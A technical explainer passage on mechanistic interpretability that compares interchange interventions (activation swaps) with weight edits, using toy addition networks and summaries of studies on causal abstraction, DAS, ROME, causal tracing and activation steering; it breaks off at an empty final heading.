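A variant of the addition network shows what this adds to ordinary training. Let

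u = x1 + x2 + g·x3

y = u + (1 − g)·x3,

where g is a weight. The output is x1 + x2 + x3 whatever g is, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer one value over another. Now swap u. The high-level model predicts s1 + s2 + b3, but the network gives

s1 + s2 + g·s3 + (1 − g)·b3,

which is wrong by g(s3 − b3). With g = 1, the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the output is 15 instead of 12. Squaring the error gives a loss of 9g² for this pair, and gradient descent drives g towards 0. At g = 0, u holds only the sum of the first two numbers, and every swap gives the predicted answer.

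Changing g from 1 to 0 is a static weight edit that leaves every ordinary answer the same but changes the result of every swap in which s3 and b3 differ. The edit doesn't perform a swap, since the 9 still has to come from a separate run on (4, 5, 6). High interchange intervention accuracy after IIT describes only the trained network. The original network, with g = 1, answered equally well, but its u did not hold just the sum of the first two numbers.

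## What do swaps show about a model's algorithm that weight edits do not?

Swaps can distinguish the network with g = 1 from the one that training produced, with g = 0, but checking whether their answers are correct cannot. To say what the swaps establish, we need a way to describe a network and the algorithm it might follow in the same terms, and a test of whether the two match.

### Fixing a value and changing a rule

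*Causal Abstraction* describes both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, the rule that computes its value from the other variables. In the addition network, the variables are x1, x2, x3, S and y, and the mechanism for S is x1 + x2. Neural networks are unusually convenient causal models because researchers know every mechanism exactly and can change any of them. Calling these models causal only gives a meaning to interventions in the computation, as Asiaee points out in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026). It is not a claim about the outside world.

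An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention puts a constant in place of the old rule, such as S = 9. A soft intervention puts in another function, such as S = 2x1 + x2. *Causal Abstraction* adds a broader kind, the interventional, which takes the old rule and turns it into a new one, as in "whatever S was, add 1". Applying S = 9 or S = 2x1 + x2 a second time changes nothing, but applying "add 1" twice adds 2. A constant is a simple function, so every hard intervention is also a soft one, and every soft intervention is an interventional that ignores the old rule. The table gives the narrowest kind that fits each edit:

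| Edit | New rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Swap at S from the source (4, 5, 6) | S = 9 | hard |
| Set the weights into S to zero and its bias to 9 | S = 9 | hard |
| Change the x1-to-S weight to 2 | S = 2x1 + x2 | soft |
| Raise the bias on S by 1, whatever the rule was | S = old rule + 1 | interventional |
| Swap the sum's direction in the rotated network | old rules for h1 and h2, with the sum's part set to 9 | interventional |

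A distributed swap needs the broadest kind of intervention because it has to keep part of what the old rule computes. *Causal Abstraction* gives the simpler example of changing one digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 9 turns 47 into 97 and 12 into 92, so the result depends on the old number. But if we treat each digit as a separate variable, the edit just sets one variable to 9. Similarly, a distributed swap becomes a hard intervention if we describe the activation in rotated coordinates.

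*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) uses a weight change as its example of an intervention that isn't hard, because it changes how a variable is computed without fixing the variable's value. The paper also requires that the new rule use only variables that the old rule used. Raising the x3-to-S weight from 0 would break this requirement, although the definition in *Causal Abstraction* allows it.

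But the first two rows of the table are the same intervention, and one of them is a weight edit. A weight edit can also be a soft intervention on the network and a hard one on the algorithm. In an example from Massidda and colleagues, the low-level model multiplies two whole numbers and the high-level model tracks only whether each is even. Doubling the second number, as doubling a weight would, doesn't fix its value but always makes it even, which fixes "the second number is even" to True in the high-level model. So the kind of intervention can't explain why swaps and weight edits differ as evidence.

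### When does an algorithm describe a network?

An alignment assigns a group of network variables to each variable of the high-level model. The groups don't overlap, and some network variables can be left out. The alignment also maps each group's values to values of its high-level variable.

The high-level model H is a causal abstraction of the network L if intervening and translating give the same result in either order. One can intervene in the network and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention and apply it to the high-level model:

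τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is its counterpart in the high-level model, and τ translates the network's whole state into a state of the high-level model. The equation has to hold for every intervention that the alignment covers. Running the network on an ordinary input is one such intervention, since it fixes the input variables, but ordinary inputs are only a small part of the set.

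A network from *Causal Abstraction* that returns the larger of two positive numbers shows how much the other interventions matter. It computes

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

Z = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)/2.

On (3, 5), the hidden values are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. The paper simplifies the network by dropping Y3, merging Y1 and Y2 into one variable, and then merging that variable's values into two, which record whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting algorithm checks which number is larger and returns it, so it gives the right answer on every input.

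A swap shows that the network does not implement this algorithm. On the source input (8, 2), Y1 and Y2 are 6 and 0. Inserting these values into the network's run on the base input (3, 5) gives (6 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the check to "the first number is larger", so it returns the base's first number, 3. *Causal Abstraction* presents the algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but it isn't one by the paper's own definition. An algorithm that adds half the sum of the inputs to half their absolute difference correctly predicts 7. It also predicts the result of every other swap of Y1 and Y2, because the network's output depends on them only through their sum, which is |x1 − x2|. One swap is therefore enough to reject the first algorithm, even though both algorithms give the same output on every input.

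### Hierarchical equality

The paper's main example of a network that passes the test is one that compares two pairs of objects. The high-level model checks whether the two objects in each pair are equal. Let E1 and E2 be the results for the first and second pair. The model outputs True if E1 equals E2.

| Run | E1 | E2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | True | False | False |
| Source (B, A, C, C) | False | True | False |
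| Base with E2 from the source | True | True | True |

If the network follows this algorithm, replacing the base's activations for the second pair with the source's must change the base's answer from False to True. Both inputs give False on their own, so swapping a site that only carried the source's final answer would leave the output False.

In the paper's hand-built network, two numbers represent each object, and four neurons in the first hidden layer measure the distance between the two objects in each pair. The distance is 0 if the objects match. Otherwise it is about 1.58, 1.62 or 1.30, depending on which two of the three objects are compared. The alignment translates 0 into True and the other distances into False. Merging the nonzero distances this way loses nothing that affects the answer, because the weights of the later layers make the answer depend only on whether each distance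 is zero. A similar merging failed in the network that finds the larger number, because that network's output depended on the size of the difference.

The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 single-source swaps for each check, and taking E1 from one source and E2 from another gives 81³ = 531,441 double swaps. The network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them. If the single swaps succeed, the double swaps must too, because the eight neurons are the only route to the output. When one half of these neurons is taken from source s and the other from source t, the network ends up in the same state as in a single swap with s as the base and t as the source, whatever the original base was. In a network with skip connections, double swaps would also show whether the base still influences the output by another route.

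### Counting the matches

For a trained network, perfect agreement is rare, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy. Let v(s) be the value of the high-level variable on the source s, and let H(b, v(s)) be the high-level model's answer on the base b with that variable set to v(s). As before, g(h(s), b) is the network's output after the swap. Then

IIA = average of 1[g(h(s), b) = H(b, v(s))],

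where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The average runs over pairs (b, s) drawn from some distribution. If every base is its own source, IIA is just ordinary accuracy, which can't distinguish between algorithms that solve the same task.

The choice of pairs also matters in less extreme cases. In the equality task, a site with no effect on the output still scores 56% overall because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. It scores zero on the swaps that should change it.

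*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the distribution of interventions as part of the claim. Suppose an experiment swaps each high-level variable independently with probability p. With p = 0.1 most runs stay close to normal, while p = 0.5 disturbs half the variables on average, so the two scores measure different things. By the paper's simple bound, 738 random swaps are enough to estimate IIA to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 are enough for 0.01. This assumes that the researcher fixes the number in advance. A researcher who stops when the score looks good needs wider intervals, and one who searches for failures has to reweight the results to recover the original average.

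### What matching swaps support

If every swap gives the predicted output, then within the tested inputs and under the chosen alignment, the site carries the variable's value, and later computation uses that value as the algorithm does. Different swaps support these two claims. In the addition network, the sources (4, 5, 6) and (7, 2, 0) have the same sum for their first two numbers and give the same output on every base, so their other differences have no effect through S. Sources with different sums change the output by exactly the amount the algorithm predicts, which shows how the network uses the sum. Geiger and colleagues likewise separate what a site encodes from its causal role.

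The claim is about information that the network uses. An activation might also correlate with x3, but if the output after every swap follows the base's x3 rather than the source's, later layers don't use the site's information about x3. A probe can't show whether the network uses the information. Suppose the addition network had another neuron that computed x1 + x2 but had no connection to the output. A probe could recover the sum from it perfectly, but swapping its activation would leave the answer at 6.

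Attribution methods measure effects on the output, but they give each activation a single score. On the input (1, 2, 3), S and x3 each contribute 3 to the answer of 6, so they get the same score even though S is the sum of the first two inputs and x3 is a copy of the third.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to a version of BERT trained on sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The high-level model compares matching words first, then the phrases they belong to, and finally the whole sentences. BERT was right on about 88% of the test pairs, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. Accuracy alone couldn't show whether BERT had learned anything like this tree of comparisons. By swapping activations, Geiger and colleagues found evidence that BERT had learned part of the tree, but they found no such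 structure in the LSTM.

Even a perfect score doesn't single out one algorithm. If an altered addition network stored 2(x1 + x2) and halved it before adding x3, every swap would give the same result as in the original. This ambiguity is harmless because the alignment can translate the doubled value back. Other algorithms might differ in more interesting ways and still predict the same outputs for every swap a researcher ran. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set of explanations an equivalence class and argues that researchers should say which class their evidence identifies.

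They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If replacing an activation changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't follow that this is the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect extends to new attempts to get round it. They also doubt counterfactual claims about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention nobody observed. Their objection applies to edits and prompts that nobody has run, but it is partly too cautious for a deterministic network, because one can run the prompt again with the edit in place.

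### Four networks that add

A successful weight edit supports different claims from a swap. It shows that a particular change to the parameters is enough to produce some new behaviour, so someone who can edit the weights can control that behaviour. If the researcher also tests new inputs, it shows that the change persists across them, which a swap made during a single run can't show. The researcher doesn't need to know what the edited part was doing before to establish any of this.

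Each of the four networks below returns x1 + x2 + x3 and has one hidden unit u. The numbers are the outputs on (1, 2, 3), where the normal answer is 6.

| Network | Bias on u raised by 1 | u set to 0 | u from (4, 5, 6) | u from (7, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two: u = x1 + x2, y = u + x3 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Last two: u = x2 + x3, y = x1 + u | 7 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Gate: u = 1, y = u(x1 + x2) + x3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
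| Spare: u = 0, y = x1 + x2 + x3 + u | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Raising the bias makes the first-two, last-two and spare networks all give an answer that is one too high on every input. The edit gives complete control over the size of this error, but it doesn't show which numbers the network adds first, or even that u normally has no effect in the spare network.

*Causal Abstraction* argues that if swaps at a site have the effects that an algorithm predicts, a researcher can control the output by choosing suitable sources. But control over the output doesn't imply that swaps will have those effects. Steering can push an activation to values that no input produces, and it may act on an activation that is the same for all inputs. Swapping that activation between inputs replaces its value with the same value and changes nothing. The paper makes this point about steering, but it also applies to the bias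 edit in the spare network, which changes u from a constant 0 to a constant 1.

The control swaps provide also has limits. In the first-two network with inputs from 0 to 9, u can only take values from 0 to 18, so no swap can raise the answer on (1, 2, 3) above 21, while changing a bias can make it any number.

The swap columns also show why one source isn't enough. With (4, 5, 6), the first-two network computes 9 + 3 and the last-two network computes 1 + 11. Both return 12, but their outputs differ with the second source.

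### Whether a site matters, and how

Setting u to 0 is an ablation. It detects a difference that the swaps miss, since the gate network's answer drops from 6 to 3 while the spare network's stays at 6. But it can't distinguish the gate network from the first-two network. Both return 3, although u holds a sum in the first-two network and, in the gate network, a constant that lets the sum through.

*Causal Abstraction* explains this limit by treating ablation as a test of a very simple high-level model with an input, an output and a switch that records whether the ablation has taken place. For example, erasing the concept "dog" from an image-captioning model should make it fail on pictures of dogs and leave other captions unchanged. The high-level model has a switch for the erasure, but no variable for the concept itself or its possible values. Ablation can therefore show that a model uses a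 concept, but not how. Studies that cut every connection outside a proposed circuit have the same structure. If the behaviour survives, the remaining connections are sufficient for it, but the result doesn't show what each of them computes.

Causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues used to study gender bias, measures how much of the input's effect on the output passes through the site. Changing the input of the addition network from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the answer from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. Keeping the original input but inserting the new S, which is 9, raises the answer from 6 to 12, so the indirect effect through S is 6. Changing the input but holding S at 3 gives 3 + 6 = 9, a direct effect of 3. If the indirect effect equals the total effect for every change of input, the site is a complete mediator. This shows that the whole effect passes through the site,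 but not in what form. For example, the final output y is always a complete mediator, but swapping it reveals nothing about the steps that produced it.

Causal scrubbing, from 2022, comes closer to testing an algorithm. It uses the high-level model to choose sources that should make no difference. If a connection matters under the hypothesis, the method takes activations from random inputs with the same high-level value as the base. Otherwise, it takes them from any random input. It makes these swaps recursively through the whole network and measures how much of the original performance remains.

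For the network that finds the larger of two numbers, suppose the hypothesis is that Y1 and Y2 record only which number is larger. For the base (3, 5), scrubbing may then take their values from (2, 9), where the second number is also larger. The output becomes (0 + 7 + 8)/2 = 7.5 instead of 5, so scrubbing rejects the hypothesis, as the earlier swap did. If the hypothesis is instead that Y1 and Y2 record the absolute difference, scrubbing may take their values from (9, 7), which leaves the output at 5.

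Causal scrubbing tests whether the details an algorithm ignores are really irrelevant. It never sets a high-level variable to a new value and checks the resulting answer, so *Causal Abstraction* models it with the same three variables as an ablation, even though all its activations come from other inputs.

### Would a family of weight edits do as well?

Weight edits can also provide evidence about a model's algorithm, as the addition network shows. As explained in the argument against a single weight change, 19 weight edits can reproduce every swap at S for inputs from 0 to 9. Suppose a researcher runs the original network on all 1,000 sources, records S each time, and builds one edited network for each value found. Running each of the 19 networks on all 1,000 bases gives 19,000 outputs. These match the swap outputs for all million pairs of base and source, so they support the same claim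 about S. The recorded values are evidence too. There are only 19 of them, one for each sum of x1 and x2, so S carries nothing about x1 and x2 beyond their sum.

Asiaee uses this link between interventions and weights to make networks smaller. Fixing unit j at a constant c is a hard intervention. If the next layer computes Wa + d, where a is the vector of unit activations, one can delete unit j and its column Wⱼ and add cWⱼ to d. The smaller network has exactly the same outputs as the original with unit j fixed at c. The method can also replace a unit with a linear function of the units it keeps. It then treats the smaller network as a high-level model of the original and tests this by swapping the remaining units' activations between inputs in both networks.

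Asiaee pruned part of a small image-recognition transformer using different methods, then fine-tuned it. Every method, including one that removed units at random, came within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy. Good accuracy after a weight edit was therefore very little evidence of which units the original network relied on, which is why checking with swaps is useful. In separate experiments on other image networks, one of the new methods did better on swap tests, although its gains in interchange accuracy were small.

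The 19 edits are informative because their values come from real inputs and vary, and because an algorithm predicts the output for each one. A single edit that sets S to 9 lacks this variation. An edit that sets S to 40 uses a value that no input from 0 to 9 produces, so the result depends on how later layers handle a state outside their usual range. ROME optimises its inserted value to produce the new answer. If the model then gives that answer, the method has worked, but this doesn't test a prediction about how the model used the old value.

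Like weight edits, many activation edits don't test a proposed algorithm. A steering vector usually isn't the difference between two states that an algorithm distinguishes, and a map of patching effects across layers involves no algorithm. Asiaee separates claims that a simpler model matches a network under intervention from claims that a component affects a behaviour. Most activation patching supports only the second kind of claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that a successful intervention may not confirm an interpretation of the computation that runs without it. This problem can affect carefully matched swaps too.

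Swaps are mostly more practical than a family of weight edits for testing an algorithm. A swap only inserts a saved vector, while weight editing requires a newly edited network for every value, and an exact edit may not be possible in a transformer.

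## What have experiments found when swaps are compared with fixed edits?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that, for individual facts, there is almost no connection between the layers where activation patching locates a fact and the layers where editing it works well. Meng and colleagues had assumed such a connection when they chose the layers that ROME edits. Later experiments compared activation edits and weight edits in other ways, and several found edits that succeed at sites the model doesn't normally use for the behaviour being edited.

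### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that gives each true fact a false replacement, such as Sweden instead of Spain for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. For each fact, they measured two things at the same layer. One was the causal tracing effect, or how far a patch restored the true answer's probability after noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measurement was how well a ROME edit at that layer installed the false answer:

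rewrite score = (p edited − p original) / (1 − p original),

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.99 gives a score of 0.99.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, although they should be if edits work best where the model carries the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across the nine layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

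ROME's success at almost every layer partly explains this result. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects lower scores at the last layer. But the mismatch persisted in broader tests. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods: ROME, the related method MEMIT, which spreads its update over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They also tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in these tests, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

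Tracing results were most clearly linked to editing success when the editing task resembled tracing, with the weights fine-tuned to give the true answer from a noised subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer. Checks with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and zero ablation in place of tracing supported the main finding, although all the tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

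The tracing results can still be correct, because editing a site can change an answer even if that site doesn't hold the relevant information. In the addition network, raising the bias on y changes every answer just as much as raising the bias on S does, although only S holds x1 + x2. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

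### A direction with a disconnected part and a dormant part

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a mechanism that might explain this mismatch. They began with a problem in swapping a single direction, which a network with three hidden neurons can show:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2·h2 + h3

The network copies its input x to its output y, using only the neuron h3. The neuron h1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The neuron h2 could change the output, but it has the same value for every input, so they call it dormant. Swapping either neuron's value alone between inputs doesn't change the output.

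Now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, with hidden vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The two vectors differ by 4 in the sum h1 + h2, and the swap divides this difference equally between the two neurons:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).

The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred the source's number. The information came from h1, but the effect came from h2, which took the value 2, and no input produces that value. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction would have perfect IIA. No static weight edit could reproduce all these swaps either, because the output changes with the source. The result of a swap can therefore depend on both inputs exactly as predicted without the swap using the network's normal route.

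An MLP has room for many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 hidden numbers into the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions of the hidden vector have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem there, using the task with sentences about Mary and John. Their base and source sentences differed only in which name came first. Swapping the information about name order should send the Name Mover heads to the wrong name and make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

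They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden vector of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch cut the average logit difference between the right and wrong names. A cut of more than 100% generally means the wrong name now has the higher logit.

| Site in layer 8 | Whole vector | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
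|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden vector | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. Swapping the whole hidden vector even made the model slightly more confident in the right name, probably because this sets the dormant part to a value from a real input. Such a direction can exist even if the MLP's weights are untrained. Makelov and colleagues report finding one with an even stronger effect after replacing those weights with random matrices.

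The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect. Its disconnected part was identified using the query matrices of the Name Mover heads, because these heads read the position signal. The residual stream is a bottleneck, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch, but in the MLP the signal can bypass the patched site through the skip connection.

They expect the problem wherever an MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the signal, so its hidden vector varies with the signal even if the model doesn't use the result. Because the hidden layer is wider than the stream, some hidden direction can write the signal back. DAS can then combine a direction that varies with the signal and one that writes it. This argument is informal, and their experiments cover only two tasks in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. Both models date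 from 2019, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the same combination is possible in any MLP with a wide hidden layer.

### From a one-direction patch to a rank-one edit

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a separate DAS direction for each pair. Patching along that direction at the subject's last token often switched the model's answer to the other fact's. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated the effect, and swapping the MLP's entire hidden vector had almost no effect.

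They then showed that every such patch has a matching weight edit. Let h(b) and h(s) be the MLP's hidden vectors at the patched token for the base and the source, W the MLP's second matrix and r the patched direction, with length 1. The two vectors differ along r by

d = rᵀ(h(s) − h(b)),

so the patch changes the MLP's output from Wh(b) to Wh(b) + d·Wr. The rank-one edit

W′ = W + (d·Wr)qᵀ / (qᵀh(b))

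has the same form as ROME's and gives the same output as the patch at that token, for any q with qᵀh(b) ≠ 0.

The network with three hidden neurons shows how limited this match is. For the base 1 and the source 5, the edit must add 4 to the output. Every hidden vector in that network is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so for any q, the edited network returns 5x.

| Intervention | Base 1 | Base 2 |
|---|---|---|
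| Patch from source 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch from source 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Weight edit made for base 1 and source 5 | 5 | 10 |

The edit matches one of the four swaps. Its formula depends on both d and h(b), so changing the source or the base generally requires a new edit. This result is consistent with the proof that no single weight change can reproduce all swaps.

The edited matrix acts at every token, so Makelov and colleagues also tested whether it still changed the fact that GPT-2 XL recalled. They found negligible differences between the effects of the edit and the patch.

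This could explain how ROME succeeds at layers that don't store the fact. The hidden vector at "Eiffel Tower" differs from the one at "Colosseum" even in an MLP that contributes nothing to recalling their locations. A rank-one edit can connect this difference to a direction that changes the answer. The argument shows that such edits are possible, but not that most of the successful edits in GPT-J worked this way.

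### Is it an illusion?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda published an earlier version of the paper in November 2023 and called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Several of the researchers behind DAS objected. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that such directions are a feature of distributed representations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that the activations real inputs produce usually vary partly along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction can also have a disconnected part. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the later version of the paper it criticises.

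Wu and colleagues tried to show this with the three-neuron network. The direction (0, 0, 1) swaps only h3, the neuron that carries the signal, so it should pass any sensible test. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, swapping along the whole direction gives 5, but they calculate that swapping along this part alone gives 1.8, so the test would classify h3 itself as an illusion.

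The calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. An ordinary swap uses a direction of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, the patch gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but carrying out the swap with the rescaled suspicious direction also gives 5. Neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network, because the output is a single number and the part that affects it always points the same way. An MLP with hundreds of outputs doesn't have this particular problem.

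The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. On the Mary and John task, the MLP direction that cut the logit difference by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to find the variable at all. The percentage cut in the logit difference can also be large when little has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same.

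Repeating the search gave an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Within that layer, the IIA rose from about 11% at the input to 48% at the attention output and 69% at the end of the block, so attention seems to contribute most of the position signal. No single head had an IIA much above zero, which suggests that several heads must supply the signal together.

They also criticise training DAS on one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. The matching high-level model is then "return the source's answer", which doesn't describe how the language model finds facts, and a direction with many adjustable numbers can easily fit one pair. They would want to train on many pairs and test on new ones. Makelov and colleagues say in the 2024 version that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

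The two groups largely agree about the data. Both find the position signal in the residual stream and very little of it in the MLP. They disagree about whether the MLP result is a false discovery or a weak one that a better measure would have rejected. High accuracy alone can't settle the question, because the misleading direction in the three-neuron network works for every pair.

### Truthfulness edits at random heads

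Some researchers use an edit's success as evidence that the edited site represents the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by finding the best edit they could at each site, including randomly chosen sites. They ran the test on Alpaca, the model from the Boundless DAS experiment, using the TruthfulQA questions.

One experiment started from an existing method that trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and selects the 16 heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones. The method then adds a fixed vector, based on the average difference between true and false answers, to each selected head's output. The edit worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random sets of 16 heads. On its own, this result seems to show that the selected heads represent truthfulness.

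But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch removed this disadvantage by training the edits directly to make true answers more likely. Let o be the combined output of the heads in one layer, and W the matrix that writes it into the residual stream. Their rank-one weight edit adds

(aᵀo)Wb,

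where training finds the vectors a and b. The vector Wb gives the direction of the change, and aᵀo sets its size for the current token. To restrict the edit to certain heads, they allowed b to be nonzero only in those heads' coordinates.

Trained edits at the 16 selected heads were about as good as a rank-one edit trained without the restriction on heads, and trained edits at the random heads often were too. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time, and found five where the edit was as effective as the unrestricted one. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

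The single-head result is slightly weaker than it sounds because only b is restricted. The edit writes through one head, but aᵀo can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch describe the unrestricted edit as fine-tuning the whole model, although it changes only the matrices that write the attention outputs. The selected heads kept a small advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers instead of judging the text the model wrote.

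Even so, a site can't be the only location of truthfulness if many unrelated sites work equally well. The experiment tests fixed edits, which use no source input, so it isn't direct evidence against interchange interventions. But DAS also trains its directions, so it faces the same risk if researchers check only whether the output changed as desired. Comparing its results with those at random sites, and testing predictions for many new sources, makes it harder for optimisation alone to support the claim.

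### Moving weights instead of activations

A component can also look important because it passes on a signal that an earlier component created. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish components that create a signal from those that pass it on by comparing a language model before and after instruction tuning. They gave both versions the same input and copied either an activation or some weights from the tuned model into the original.

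Adding a relay to the addition network shows why the results can differ:

S = x1 + x2, R = S, y = R + x3.

If training changes only the x1-to-S weight, from 1 to 2, then on the input (1, 2, 3), S and R rise from 3 to 4, and the answer rises from 6 to 7.

| What comes from the tuned network | Output of the original network |
|---|---|
| Activation of S | 7 |
| Activation of R | 7 |
| Weights into S | 7 |
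| Weights into R | 6 |

S and R appear equally responsible for the change in the activation patches, but the weight patches show that training made the change at S and that R only passes it on.

For the language models, Sun and colleagues needed a measure that worked for long answers. They took the average difference between activations with and without an instruction, and used it as a target direction. The two models differed in their similarity to this direction, and Sun and colleagues scored each component by the share of that gap that patching it closed.

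Sun and colleagues patched attention heads and individual MLP neurons in three sizes of Llama model, from 3 to 13 billion parameters, on six instructions such as "avoid commas" and "write in capital letters". In the 3-billion-parameter model with the capital-letters instruction, activation patching mainly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly picked out neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons help create the instruction signal, while the heads collect it and pass it on.

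They also traced which earlier neurons fed into the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. For the capital-letters instruction, these neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by 51% on average across the heads, and by 78% for the best-matching head. The average across all six instructions was about 35%, so the proposed chain from neurons to heads is incomplete.

The method may be biased towards neurons. The researchers replaced all of a neuron's input and output weights but only a head's query and output matrices, because heads can share key and value matrices. The method might therefore miss changes to the key or value matrices. The target direction was also reliable for only six instructions in the benchmark they used.

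A weight patch is a fixed edit, and its score shows which training changes are sufficient to recreate a signal. A component that already worked before training and didn't change will score zero, even if it is necessary. The activation patches in this study copy activations between models, so they don't test whether either model follows a particular algorithm. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of where a model stores facts it learns during fine-tuning.

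### Writing a new state into a register

A researcher can show that a model uses an inserted value as an algorithm predicts only if the next step in the task is known. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built such a task in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* and compared its results with those of ordinary steering.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Two bits of the state depend only on which moves have occurred. A third bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. They used two sets of rules, based on the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8, the two groups with eight elements in which order matters.

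The researchers changed the activation at the token for the current third bit so that it represented the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. To do this, they added the difference between the average activations for the two states, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace. This difference has opposite signs for changing 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so one fixed steering vector couldn't make both changes.

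Suppose the bit is 0 and the edit changes it to 1. If the next move flips the bit, the model should now write 0, and if the move keeps the bit, it should write 1. An edit that only pushes the model towards one answer can't produce both outputs. When the original and edited states led to different results, the model's next bit followed the edited state 80% of the time with Q8 and 91% with D8. With edits of the same rank in random or perpendicular subspaces, it did so only about 2% of the time.

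Shih and colleagues also kept the edited state and changed the next move, and the model's prediction usually changed to match. In another test, they did a true swap by inserting an activation from a second input where the opposite state really occurred. In that input, the next bit was different from the one the current move required. With Q8, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the source's original continuation in 20%, the reverse of what a swap that transferred an answer would have shown.

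The results were at least as strong in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%. When Qwen wrote the rest of the sequence itself, about 86% of D8 cases followed the edited branch at each of the next three states. The effect was less persistent with Q8. Shih and colleagues call the edited subspace a register because later computation reads and updates its value. These models were explicitly trained to write every state, so the result doesn't show that language models normally keep such a register for other tasks.

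### Steering beyond the natural range

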